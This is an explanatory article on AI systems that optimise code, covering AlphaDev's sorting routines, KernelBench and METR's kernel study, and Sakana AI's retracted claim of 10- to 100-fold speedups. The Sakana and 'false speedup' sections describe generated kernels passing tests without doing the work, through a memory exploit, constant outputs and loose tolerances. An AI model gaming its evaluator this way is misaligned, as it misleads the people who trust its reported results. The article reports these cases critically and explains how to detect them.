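A compiler improves code by applying rules, and it rarely finds the shortest possible version. Superoptimisation searches for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that does a given job. Massalin's 1987 superoptimiser tried sequences in order of length until one passed its tests, which works only for very short programs because the number of candidates grows so quickly with length. Ullrich and Hack (2024) calculated in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that sorting three numbers with one spare register (one of the processor's few fast storage slots) allows 64 different instructions at every step, so there are about 10²⁰ programs of 11 instructions. For four numbers and 20 instructions, there are about 10⁴⁰.

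STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken published in 2013, searches by making random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions, and scoring each result on correctness and speed. It usually keeps a change that improves the score, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. It can still get stuck near its starting point, and timing every candidate on a real processor would take too long.

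### The assembly game

AlphaDev plays a one-player game like AlphaTensor's, except that each move adds one instruction to a program. The instructions copy numbers between memory and registers, compare two numbers, or move a number conditionally. Routines that handle several list lengths can also use jumps. After each move, the system runs the unfinished program on test inputs. A neural network takes the program so far and the resulting contents of the registers and memory for each input, and guides a tree search for the next instruction.

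The reward combines a measure of how many outputs are correct with either a penalty for each instruction or the measured running time, which the paper calls latency. Since timing is slow, the network has a separate output that predicts latency, and the system timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. For each timing, the researchers ran the program on 10,000 random inputs, repeated this 1,000 times across several machines, and took the fifth percentile, on the assumption that interference from other software only slows a program down. Training took at most two days on up to 16 cores of Google's TPU v3, with up to 512 further processes playing games.

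Testing every possible ordering of the inputs can prove a sorting routine correct, because the routine contains no constants and only compares its inputs with one another. Three numbers have 13 orderings, counting ties, five have 541, and seven have 47,293. For longer routines, Mankowitz and colleagues wanted to test only sequences of 0s and 1s, which is enough to prove a sorting network correct. They found that this is not always enough for programs made of processor instructions, and they give a 26-instruction program that sorts every sequence of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that it is enough if the program uses conditional moves only in certain ways, and they restricted the search for six to eight numbers to such programs.

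### The instruction that AlphaDev removed

On an x86 processor, a compare-and-swap takes four instructions: a copy of one number to a spare register, a comparison, and two conditional moves. The copy is necessary because the first conditional move overwrites a number that the second one needs. Three compare-and-swaps take 12 instructions, and loading and storing three numbers takes six, for a total of 18, compared with 17 in AlphaDev's program.

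The program sorts three numbers, x, y and z. It first puts y and z in order, so that y ≤ z. Then it compares x with z, puts the larger in z and writes the smaller to a spare register, t. The original x stays in its own register. Now z holds the largest number, and the last step puts the other two in order.

| Standard last step | AlphaDev's last step |
|---|---|
| copy t to a second spare register, s | |
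| compare y with t | compare x with y |
| if y < t, copy y to t | if x ≤ y, copy y to t |
| if y < t, copy s to y | if x > y, copy y to x |
| result in order: t, y, z | result in order: x, t, z |

The standard step finds the smallest number by comparing y with the smaller of x and z. After the first step, z can't be smaller than y, so the smallest number is the smaller of x and y. If that is x, then y is the middle number. Otherwise the middle number is the smaller of x and z, which t already holds. Both conditional moves read y without changing it, so the program needs no copy. With 7, 3 and 5, the first two steps leave x = 7, y = 3, t = 5 and z = 7. Since 7 > 3, x becomes 3, and the result is 3, 5, 7.

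DeepMind named this the AlphaDev swap move. A second trick, the copy move, similarly saves one instruction in the routine for eight numbers. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) compared the tricks to "move 37", a surprising move that its Go program AlphaGo made against a champion. Ullrich and Hack agree that a compiler's usual methods for removing copies would miss the swap move, since finding it takes reasoning about minimums and maximums. They also point out that copying between registers is one of the least demanding things a processor does. The processor normally just relabels a register, so the copy takes up room in the instruction stream but no time on an arithmetic unit.

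### Instruction counts and running times

The human benchmark for each sorting routine was a sorting network or a program built from several networks. The benchmark for VarInt, a decoder for stored numbers, was the existing open-source code. "Variable" routines accept any list up to the stated length. The speedups come from separate searches that optimised running time directly.

| Routine | Human benchmark, instructions | AlphaDev, instructions | Speedup |
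|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | |
| Variable sort, up to 3 | 33 | 21 | 1.04 |
| Variable sort, up to 4 | 66 | 37 | 1.06 |
| Variable sort, up to 5 | 115 | 63 | 1.06 |
| VarInt decoding | 31 | 27 | 3.04 |

AlphaDev cut almost half the instructions from the variable routines, but they ran only slightly faster. The benchmark routine for up to four numbers checks the length of the list and jumps to a separate network for two, three or four. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers and then inserts the fourth if there is one, so it doesn't need a full separate network for four. Any single run would have skipped much of the code AlphaDev removed, so removing it saved little time.

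Length predicts running time well only for code without branches. Across correct programs that sort three to seven numbers, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98. For the variable routine, which sorts up to five numbers, it was −0.68, so shorter programs tended to be slower. In a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions against 13 for the human solution, but it ran 1.13 times as fast because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

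VarInt decoding is a step in reading Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The format splits a number across several bytes, and one bit in each byte marks whether another byte follows. A decoder normally needs one instruction to test that bit and another to clear it, but AlphaDev found a single addition that does both. AlphaDev's decoder is four instructions shorter than the existing one and three times as fast for inputs that contain a single value. Removing the existing decoder's branches probably contributed more to the speedup than the shorter length did. Unlike the sorting tests, the 80 test inputs, chosen to cover common cases, do not prove the decoder correct.

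### The 70% and the 1.7%

The AlphaDev team first translated the instructions back into C++. To sort five numbers, it used a 43-instruction program because this gave more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one. Gelmi (2022) submitted the routines in January 2022, in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, to libc++, the C++ standard library of the widely used open-source compiler project LLVM. Nikolas Klauser (2022) merged the change on 8 April, 14 months before the *Nature* paper appeared. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, nobody had changed this part of the library in over a decade.

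DeepMind's headline was that sorting became up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. The percentages are reductions in time, so 70% means a speedup of about 3.3 and 1.7% means 1.017. The paper's supplement has timings for three processors and three number formats, from which these speedups follow:

| Numbers sorted | Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | ARMv8, 32-bit integers | AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | Intel Skylake, decimals |
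|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.23 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 2.36 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 2.57 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| 16 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.995 |
| 262,144 | 1.010 | 1.017 | no significant change | 0.988 |

The 1.7% figure matches the ARM result for 32-bit integers. Across all nine combinations of processor and format, the median saving at the longest length was about 1%, and the largest was 2.8%, for 64-bit integers on the AMD chip. Sorting decimals on the Intel chip became slower for most lengths of 16 or more.

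The new routines speed up long lists less than short ones, mostly because they speed up only part of the work (Amdahl's law). On Skylake, the old library took 32.8 nanoseconds per element to sort 1,024 integers and 61.4 to sort 262,144. The longer list has 2⁸ times as many elements, so it needs about eight more rounds of splitting, which take 3.6 nanoseconds per element each and are no faster with the new routines. For five integers, the routines save 4.8 nanoseconds per element. If every element of the long list passed once through the five-element routine, the saving would still be under 8%. The measured saving was 0.6 nanoseconds per element, which suggests that the library sorts most elements without these routines.

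The swap move also contributed little to the large gains on short lists. AlphaDev's routine for four numbers has 28 instructions, the same number as the human network, yet four-element integer sorts in libc++ had speedups of 2.3 to 3.3. The baseline in these tests was libc++'s old code, which had branches. LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (2024) includes a typical four-element routine of this kind, which sorts three numbers and then moves the fourth into place with up to three nested "if" statements. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branch-free code and the swap move for the improvement, but the four-element result suggests that a hand-written network of the type Codish and colleagues tested would have produced most of it.

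The saved instruction also matters less on other processors. It is a copy, needed only because x86 conditional moves overwrite one of their inputs. ARM's equivalent instruction writes its result to a separate register, so the gains on ARM must come almost entirely from removing branches. The speedup also depends on the data. LLVM's patch notes describe tests on random integers, but on a nearly sorted list the processor guesses most branches correctly, so the old code wastes less time.

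One commenter on the patch noticed poor timings for lists of four in the version then under discussion. Arthur O'Dwyer (2022) replied that he assumed nobody minded how fast the library sorts four numbers or fewer, and that better speed on large lists would be worth some loss of speed on lists that short. By that standard, only the 1% gain on long lists matters, not the 70% gain on short ones.

### Shorter and faster than AlphaDev's routine

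Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that no program of fewer than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. The proof covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days. The next month, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The first has 14 instructions and contains a loop. It orders the first two numbers, then compares the larger with the third. If those are out of order, it swaps them and starts again. The second has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes all three comparisons, combines the results into an index, and uses a small table to look up where to store each number.

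The original claim is right for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. Ullrich and Hack also searched this class exhaustively and confirmed that the minimum is 17 instructions, including the six loads and stores. Neri's programs need jumps or arithmetic instructions, which are outside this class.

Neri's speed test is more damaging. He wrote the three-element network in plain C++, in a version so simple that he thought someone had very likely written it before. Compilers turned it into 18 instructions, which ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction program, depending on the compiler and processor. He subtracted the time the test program spent choosing inputs, which would have made the two speeds look closer. But he timed DeepMind's published assembly code, not the C++ version in libc++, so library users may see a different gap.

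### The same routines from a notebook computer

Ullrich and Hack, at Saarland University, then found routines for three to five numbers without any machine learning. Their program builds up instruction sequences one step at a time. For each partial sequence, it records what the registers would hold for every possible starting order. This lets it discard most of the search:

- If two partial programs leave the registers in the same state for every starting order, it keeps only one.
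- It drops a program that has overwritten one of the numbers, since nothing can bring the number back.
- It drops a program if even one starting order would need more instructions than remain.
- It counts how many different arrangements of the numbers are left, and drops programs that lag too far behind the best one of the previous length.

Only the last rule can discard a shortest program. In its strictest form, it keeps 222 of the 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three numbers, which is enough when only one is needed.

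| Search time | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 1,050 minutes |
| AlphaDev's stochastic variant, starting from a correct program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 345 minutes |
| Ullrich and Hack | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

AlphaDev ran on TPUs, and Ullrich and Hack on a notebook. They had to rely on DeepMind's published times because the search code isn't public. They also had the advantage of knowing what length to aim for, and built their rules around sorting, while AlphaDev's method carried over to VarInt with little change. (It too had some human help, such as a ban on two comparisons in a row.)

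The stochastic variant in the table was DeepMind's own adaptation of STOKE. It failed to find the shortest routines from scratch, but when it started from a correct network, it matched AlphaDev on three to five numbers with less computation. AlphaDev kept its lead only on the variable routines, where length is a poor predictor of speed. The stochastic search examined too many programs to time them, up to 31 trillion compared with at most 12 million for AlphaDev. The original STOKE did worse in Ullrich and Hack's tests, where it never found a correct three-number program from scratch and couldn't shorten a correct one to the minimum length.

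A two-week exhaustive search on the notebook also showed that sorting four numbers with copies, comparisons and conditional moves takes at least 20 instructions, not counting loads and stores. The ordinary sorting network already uses 20, so AlphaDev, which matched it, could not have done better.

With all the shortest three-number programs in hand, Ullrich and Hack timed every one. They also put the programs inside quicksort and mergesort, a method that sorts pieces and then merges them. Their times give these speedups over the C++ standard library's own sort:

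| Three-number routine | Alone | Inside quicksort | Inside mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 4.3 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Neri | 4.1 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Plain C++ using swaps | 4.4 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Fastest of the 5,602 | 5.0 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Slowest of the 5,602 | 2.7 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

All 5,602 programs have the same number of instructions, yet the fastest is almost twice as fast as the slowest when run alone. The order of instructions and the dependencies between them evidently matter more than removing one instruction. Neri's code is slower than AlphaDev's when run alone but faster inside both larger sorts, so part of his objection holds. The good routines differ by only a few percent, and some of the fastest one's lead may be due to chance, since it was selected from thousands of timed programs.

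Changing the kind of instruction gave a larger speedup. Processors have instructions that take the minimum or maximum of two numbers, and with these a compare-and-swap takes three instructions instead of four. For three numbers, an ordinary sorting network built this way was 1.10 times as fast as the best conditional-move program. Ullrich and Hack's search removed one instruction from the network, which raised the total speedup to 1.27. For five numbers, the total speedup was 1.39. Ullrich and Hack presented the work in a session for distinguished papers at CGO, a compiler conference, in March 2025.

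Neither they nor Neri points to an earlier program that used the swap move, so it may well be new, although branch-free sorting networks already existed.

### Hashing, and where the routines stand

DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to hashing, which turns data such as a user name into a number that a program uses to find it. Mankowitz and Michi announced that the new code was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and that Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library, had adopted it. The speedup is 1.30 if the 30% refers to speed, or 1.43 if it refers to running time. A hash function also has to avoid giving many inputs the same number, but the announcement has no figures for that. The *Nature* paper mentions hashing only as something AlphaDev could do in theory, so there is less evidence for this result than for sorting.

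The sorting routines remained in use after the first round of criticism. According to LLVM's change log, developers simplified libc++'s sort in August 2024 but kept the branch-free versions for data types that allow them. DeepMind estimates that programs call these routines trillions of times a day. It cites an Amazon post about its storage service, a list of LLVM's users and an article on Google's code repository, none of which appears to include a count of calls to a sorting function. Even if the estimate is right, each call saves a few nanoseconds per element, and about 1% of the time on long lists.

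Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged that working with individual instructions gets harder as programs grow. They said the team was exploring whether AlphaDev could optimise C++ code directly.

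## The first GPU kernels written by language models, and a failed claim of 100-fold speedups, early 2025

AlphaDev built its programs one processor instruction at a time, which limited it to short routines. A general-purpose language model can write a whole kernel in one attempt, using an ordinary programming language. In February 2025, three groups published measurements of how well models do this, all starting from the same 250 tasks. The researchers who compiled the tasks found that even the best model beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of them. A second group removed the faulty tasks and measured an average speedup of about 2 times on the rest. The third, the Japanese startup Sakana AI, claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, but the claim was refuted within days.

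### KernelBench and its first scores

Each KernelBench task is a short PyTorch program with inputs of a fixed size and number format. The model has to return a replacement that gives the same output in less time. Ouyang and colleagues let it choose which operations to rewrite and what to write them in, for instance CUDA or Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels. There are three levels of difficulty:

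- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix product, a normalisation or a loss function. PyTorch already calls expert-tuned libraries for many of them.
- Level 2 has 100 sequences of three to six operations, which a good kernel can merge.
- Level 3 has 50 complete networks from public code, such as the image classifier AlexNet and a small GPT.

The evaluator runs both programs on five sets of random inputs, compares the outputs and times each program. The score, fast_p, depends on a chosen speedup p:

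$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{\text{tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above } p}{\text{all tasks}}$$

With p = 0 the score is simply the share of correct kernels. The main score is fast₁, the share that are correct and faster than PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task and timed the kernels on an Nvidia L40S. These are five of the seven models they tested:

| fast₁ | Eager, level 1 | Eager, level 2 | Eager, level 3 | Compiled, level 1 | Compiled, level 2 | Compiled, level 3 |
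|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek R1, the best overall, beat PyTorch's eager mode on 49 of the 250 tasks, and o1 did so on 40. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They wrote incorrect kernels for fewer than 55% of tasks, while the other models did so for more than 70%. Nearly all of that difference came from code that crashed or didn't compile. Among kernels that ran, all the models gave wrong answers about equally often.

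On level 1 the models did much better against torch.compile, which is supposed to be the harder baseline, than against eager mode. The same Claude 3.5 Sonnet kernels beat eager mode on 10% of tasks and torch.compile on 29%. Compiled code has a small fixed overhead each time it runs, and many level 1 inputs were so small that this overhead made it slower than eager mode. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later version, enlarged the inputs, which raised the ReLU task's running time from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. PyTorch takes a few thousandths of a millisecond to launch an operation, which is a sizeable part of a 0.013-millisecond measurement.

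DeepSeek V3 solved 4% of level 2 tasks with one try at each and 37% with 100 tries, though it never produced a correct kernel for any task in a group of 34 convolution tasks. Giving models error messages and timings over several rounds of revision raised the best fast₁ scores on the three levels from 12%, 36% and 12% to 43%, 72% and 18%.

A kernel with a speedup of 1.01 adds as much to fast₁ as one with a speedup of 10, so these scores don't measure how much time the kernels would save.

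### METR's average speedup

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) addressed that question using an earlier release of KernelBench. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and it chose kernels because writing them is a bottleneck in AI research. It estimated, very roughly, that optimised kernels are worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more worldwide.

Before measuring anything, METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks because a program could pass them with little or no work. In some tasks, all the correct outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The evaluator accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed.

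Other tasks had an answer that hardly depended on the input. One type averages the output of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the answer is always 1/n. Loss functions on large random inputs have nearly the same problem. The average squared difference between two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 is always close to 1/6, so a kernel could return 0.167 without reading either list. METR also dropped tasks whose outputs were almost uniform and repaired some others by varying the network's weights.

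It then added 14 harder tasks based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, and built an agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly. The agent ran eight attempts in parallel. Whenever one finished, the agent picked an earlier attempt, favouring those that had produced fast kernels, and prompted the model to improve on it. The agent made 300 attempts per task with most models and 40 with the expensive o1.

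METR kept the fastest correct kernel for each task and took the geometric mean of the speedups. If no kernel beat PyTorch, the task counted as a speedup of 1, since a user could keep the original code.

| Source of the kernels | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Original KernelBench results, best of all models | 1.05 |
| METR's agent, best of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | 1.81 |
| METR's agent, o3-mini alone | 1.81 |
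| METR's agent, best of all models | 2.01 |

The first two rows use the same three models. METR credits the difference mainly to its agent and better prompts, which suggests that the original scores were low because little effort had gone into getting kernels out of the models. o3-mini, released weeks before the study, matched the three older models combined. METR concluded that the speedup had doubled in six months. It seems to have counted only the part of the speedup above 1, as it did when it called 1.81 about 15 times higher than 1.05.

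The agents cost up to $35 a task, compared with under $1 in the original tests. With o3-mini, the savings in computing time covered this cost on average for programs that would run for at least 27 hours on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81, a 27-hour job finishes about 12 hours sooner. Human kernel engineers often charge thousands of dollars per kernel, so METR saw a use for the agents in projects too small to hire an engineer for.

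The largest speedup was 30, and 5.4% of tasks had a speedup of at least 6.5, but these tasks alone don't explain the average. Without them, it would still be about 1.88. Of all tasks, 93% had a speedup above 1.05.

The result is weaker evidence about large training runs, because the baseline was plain PyTorch, everything ran on one GPU, and the tasks covered only the forward pass. METR estimated that leading AI companies spend around five engineer-years optimising the code that runs each new model, about 100,000 times the resources its agents used. The agents' kernels never matched the best human ones. The agents also failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known attention kernel, to new constraints.

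METR also threw out one result by hand because the kernel was "way too fast". It believed the cause was a PyTorch function that allocates memory without clearing it. The evaluator had just computed the correct answer for comparison, and the kernel's output was probably given the same memory with the answer still in it, so a kernel could pass the test almost instantly without writing anything.

### How the AI CUDA Engineer worked

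Six days later, on 20 February, Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels "10—100x faster than native and compiled kernels in PyTorch", in the words that Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, quoted. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, described how it worked. The system takes a KernelBench task through four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch program as a single function that takes the network's weights as inputs. This makes the operation easier to translate.
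2. A model translates that function into CUDA. If the code fails to compile or gives a wrong answer, another model summarises the error and the first one tries again, up to ten times.
3. An evolutionary search makes the kernel faster. In each of ten rounds, four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) propose four new kernels. The prompt shows them up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, along with measurements of where the time goes.
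4. The finished kernels go into an archive. For a new task, the system looks up the most similar programs in the archive and puts their kernels in the prompt as examples.

The search can also combine kernels. It groups the existing ones by similarity, takes the fastest from each group and asks a model to merge their ideas. On one task, multiplying lower-triangular matrices (which have only zeros above the diagonal), frequent merging gave a 4.4-fold speedup, while the search without it never beat PyTorch. Sakana later classed the PyTorch baseline for that task as wasteful.

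The archive helped with translation more than with speed. It let the system translate 6 of 15 tasks that had failed before. Three of the kernels were as fast as PyTorch's, and the other three ran 30 to 100 times slower.

Together, the models translated 229 of the 250 tasks, but some of the translations contained no new kernel. The translated ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, was a C++ program that called PyTorch's own functions for each step. That may be why the median speedup of o1-preview's level 2 translations was 1.00. The search then merged an addition and the ReLU after it into one kernel, and the speedup rose from 1.04 to about 1.4.

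Merging of this kind accounts for much of the ordinary gain and also explains why matrix products hardly improved. Lange and colleagues found the standard matrix multiplication kernels hard to beat because they are proprietary and expertly tuned, and because the models struggled to use the GPU's Tensor Cores at all.

Their own summary of the results was far more modest than the announcement. On an H100:

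| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at least as fast as eager mode | 63 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 186 of 250 |
| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Median speedup on all tasks | 1.13 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| Median on all tasks, against torch.compile | 2.53 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 1.49 |

The headline median of 1.52 excludes the 64 tasks on which the system failed to match PyTorch, and including them lowers it to 1.34. On complete networks, the typical kernel was slower than the code torch.compile produces automatically.

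The announcement's claim of 10- to 100-fold speedups came from a handful of kernels. Three of the tasks the team highlighted had speedups above 50: multiplying by a diagonal matrix (57), and two sequences of operations built around 3D convolutions (84 and 85, and higher for some versions of the second).

### The collapse of the claim

Users of the social network X downloaded the kernels and timed them. One kernel that Sakana had advertised as 150 times as fast as PyTorch's ran about three times slower, a speedup of 0.33. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a reposted news report, has the threefold slowdown and a diagnosis by Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI. Beyer found a subtle bug in Sakana's code. He also pointed out that the company had run its benchmark twice and that the "wildly different results should make them stop and think". (The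 report describes the claim as one about training, but the system only ever optimised the forward pass.)

Sakana conceded the next day. The fault was a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code that let a kernel skip the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. Lange and colleagues credit the X user main_horse with helping to find it. Sakana added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reprinted the statement above its original article.

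A fault that affects a small percentage of kernels can spoil a large share of the results, because the search keeps the fastest kernel it finds, and a kernel that skips the work runs faster than any that does it. The system tried 40 kernels per task. If 1% of kernels wrongly pass the check, independently of one another, about a third of tasks will have at least one such kernel, and the search will usually pick it.

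Lange and colleagues had known about METR's filtering but chose not to use it, to keep their results comparable with the original benchmark. They wrote that they had checked their best kernels by hand for trivial code. They had also criticised METR for reporting averages, which they thought made it hard to judge how robust the gains were. That is a reasonable objection, and a few bad kernels have little effect on their own median. But the announcement was based on the largest values, which were also the most likely to be wrong.

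The company published about 30,600 kernels, and its evaluator had marked 17,481 of them as correct. Researchers still use the archive for comparison, with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a screening procedure for 59 tasks. The procedure starts with the fastest kernel marked correct for each task. If a review finds that the kernel games the test or merely calls PyTorch, the procedure rejects it and moves on to the next fastest.

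### The corrected figures

The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, appeared in September 2025. Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an improved version of the system, with newer models, on the 200 tasks of levels 1 and 2. The average speedup was 3.13-fold, or 1.49-fold after they excluded the tasks they considered compromised.

The average of 1.49 is close to February's median of 1.52 but doesn't confirm it, because these are new kernels. The average also depends on which tasks count as compromised. The team excluded 88 of the 200 after applying tests much like METR's to the outputs and asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the PyTorch program was wasteful. About 60 of the 88 were excluded only because of Claude's judgement, so a stricter or looser reviewer could have produced a different average.

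The February highlights are a clearer case. The list includes all three tasks with speedups above 50-fold and all four level 2 tasks that the first paper singled out. The two convolution tasks also fail the output tests.

The team also built a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input sizes and several sets of weights, accepts errors of only 0.00001, and times 2,000 runs after 25 warm-up runs. It includes backward passes, which training needs and KernelBench leaves out. Most of its tasks come from a small network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), and two come from Meta's Llama language model. These are the speedups on an H100:

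| Kernel | Against eager mode | Against torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 12.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama feedforward block | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama normalisation | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| MNIST convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40 | 5.49 |
| MNIST cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 24.87 |
| MNIST linear layer | 2.21 | 6.16 |
| MNIST linear layer and ReLU | 2.65 | 5.58 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 |
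| Backward: cross-entropy loss | 0.97 | 1.98 |
| Backward: linear layer | 1.19 | 1.84 |
| Backward: linear layer and ReLU | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| Backward: max pooling | 1.14 | 1.09 |

The layer-normalisation kernel is 12.5 times as fast as PyTorch in eager mode but more than five times slower than torch.compile. The cross-entropy kernel is slower than eager mode but 25 times as fast as torch.compile. Users can choose whichever PyTorch mode is faster for each task. Compared with that choice, eight of the twelve kernels are still faster, and the median speedup across all twelve is about 1.2.

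The Llama feedforward block consists mainly of matrix products, so it is the closest of these tasks to the bulk of the work in training a language model. It ran no faster, with a speedup of 1.00. Backward passes improved by at most 20% over eager mode. Lange and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of backward kernels, and that these are harder to write because they combine merged operations with recomputed intermediate results.

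Some gains also depended on the input sizes or hardware used in the search. The kernels for layer normalisation and for a linear layer with ReLU lost speed relative to PyTorch on input sizes not used in the search. The ResNet kernel kept its advantage on new sizes, but its speedup over eager mode fell from 2.49 on the H100 to 1.34 on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

The new system also uses language models to review each kernel before it runs on the GPU. On small test sets, the reviews were correct 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the kind of error. That is accurate enough to save GPU time by discarding bad candidates, but far from accurate enough to replace running the code. The share of valid forward kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85%, and the cost per kernel fell from about $15 in February to $5.

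### Signs of a false speedup

A large speedup is easiest to get when the original code is slow. One KernelBench task multiplies by a diagonal matrix, which only scales each row by one number, but the original program did a full matrix product in which almost every multiplication was by zero. Sakana's revised system wrote a correct kernel that scales the rows, with a speedup of 51. One line of better PyTorch would do the same job, so the speedup mostly reflects how inefficient the original program was. A careful engineer's PyTorch code, run in whichever mode is faster, is a much better baseline.

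On some tasks, a kernel can give the right answer without computing anything. One of the 3D-convolution tasks that Sakana had highlighted runs the convolution, averages the result down to a single channel and applies a softmax across that channel. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the output is the same constant for every input. A kernel in the revised study wrote that constant everywhere and scored 123.6. Its source code still contained the convolution loops, but nothing used their result. Testing on more random inputs would never have exposed this, because the constant is always correct. A quick way to spot such a task is to change the input and see whether the correct output changes. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a more general safeguard, which is to judge the final code on realistic tasks separate from those the agent optimises against.

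Shared memory between the test and the reference is harder to spot, because the kernel's code may look normal and its output is correct. It tends to show up as timings that make no sense, or that change a lot when someone repeats the test in a different order. The evaluator can prevent it by filling the output memory with junk before each kernel runs, or by computing the reference answer in a separate process.

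A few tasks can also account for much of an average speedup. If the 3.13 in Sakana's revised study is an ordinary mean over 200 tasks, the diagonal-matrix kernel and the constant-output kernel together contribute 0.87 of it. The full list of speedups would show how much each task contributes.

The last check is to calculate the minimum running time from the chip's peak rates. For the 8,192×8,192 product with a batch of 512, that minimum is 69 microseconds on an H100. If PyTorch takes 100 microseconds, no kernel that does the same arithmetic can have a speedup above 1.45. A higher figure means the kernel does less work, uses less precise numbers, or is wrong. Doing less work can be legitimate, as it was for the diagonal matrix. But a speedup of 150 over a tuned library kernel would require the library to run at under 1% of the chip's limit. Sakana could have ruled that out before its announcement.

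## AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices

In May 2025, three months after Sakana's retraction, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which also has language models rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that Strassen's method uses. This result can't come from a loophole in an evaluator, because anyone can check the algorithm exactly. There are doubts about whether it was the first method of its kind and whether it can make matrix multiplication faster.

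### From marked code to scored programs

A user starts AlphaEvolve with a program and a scoring function. Comments in the program mark the blocks that the system may change, and the rest of the code stays fixed. The marked blocks can be as crude as a function that returns a constant, provided the program runs. The scoring function runs the program and returns one or more numbers to maximise. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

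1. It takes a parent program from its database, along with several other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add equations, explanations or whole papers. Some of the wording varies at random, and a language model can write extra instructions, which evolve in a database of their own.
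3. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Pro proposes edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the current code and gives the text to put in its place. Flash is fast and supplies many ideas, while Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
4. Evaluators run the new program in stages. It faces a small test first and moves on to harder ones only if it does well, so a bad candidate costs little. A good one can use about 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines.
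5. The program and its scores go into the database.

The database has to keep the best programs without letting near-copies of one crowd out the rest. Its design borrows from MAP-elites, which sorts candidates into types and keeps the best of each, and from "island" methods, which evolve several populations separately. Scoring programs on several measures also helps, even when the researchers care about only one. Programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so the prompts contain a wider range of ideas.

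AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023 that also had a language model evolve code. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper compares the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
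| Language-model samples | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | better models give better results |
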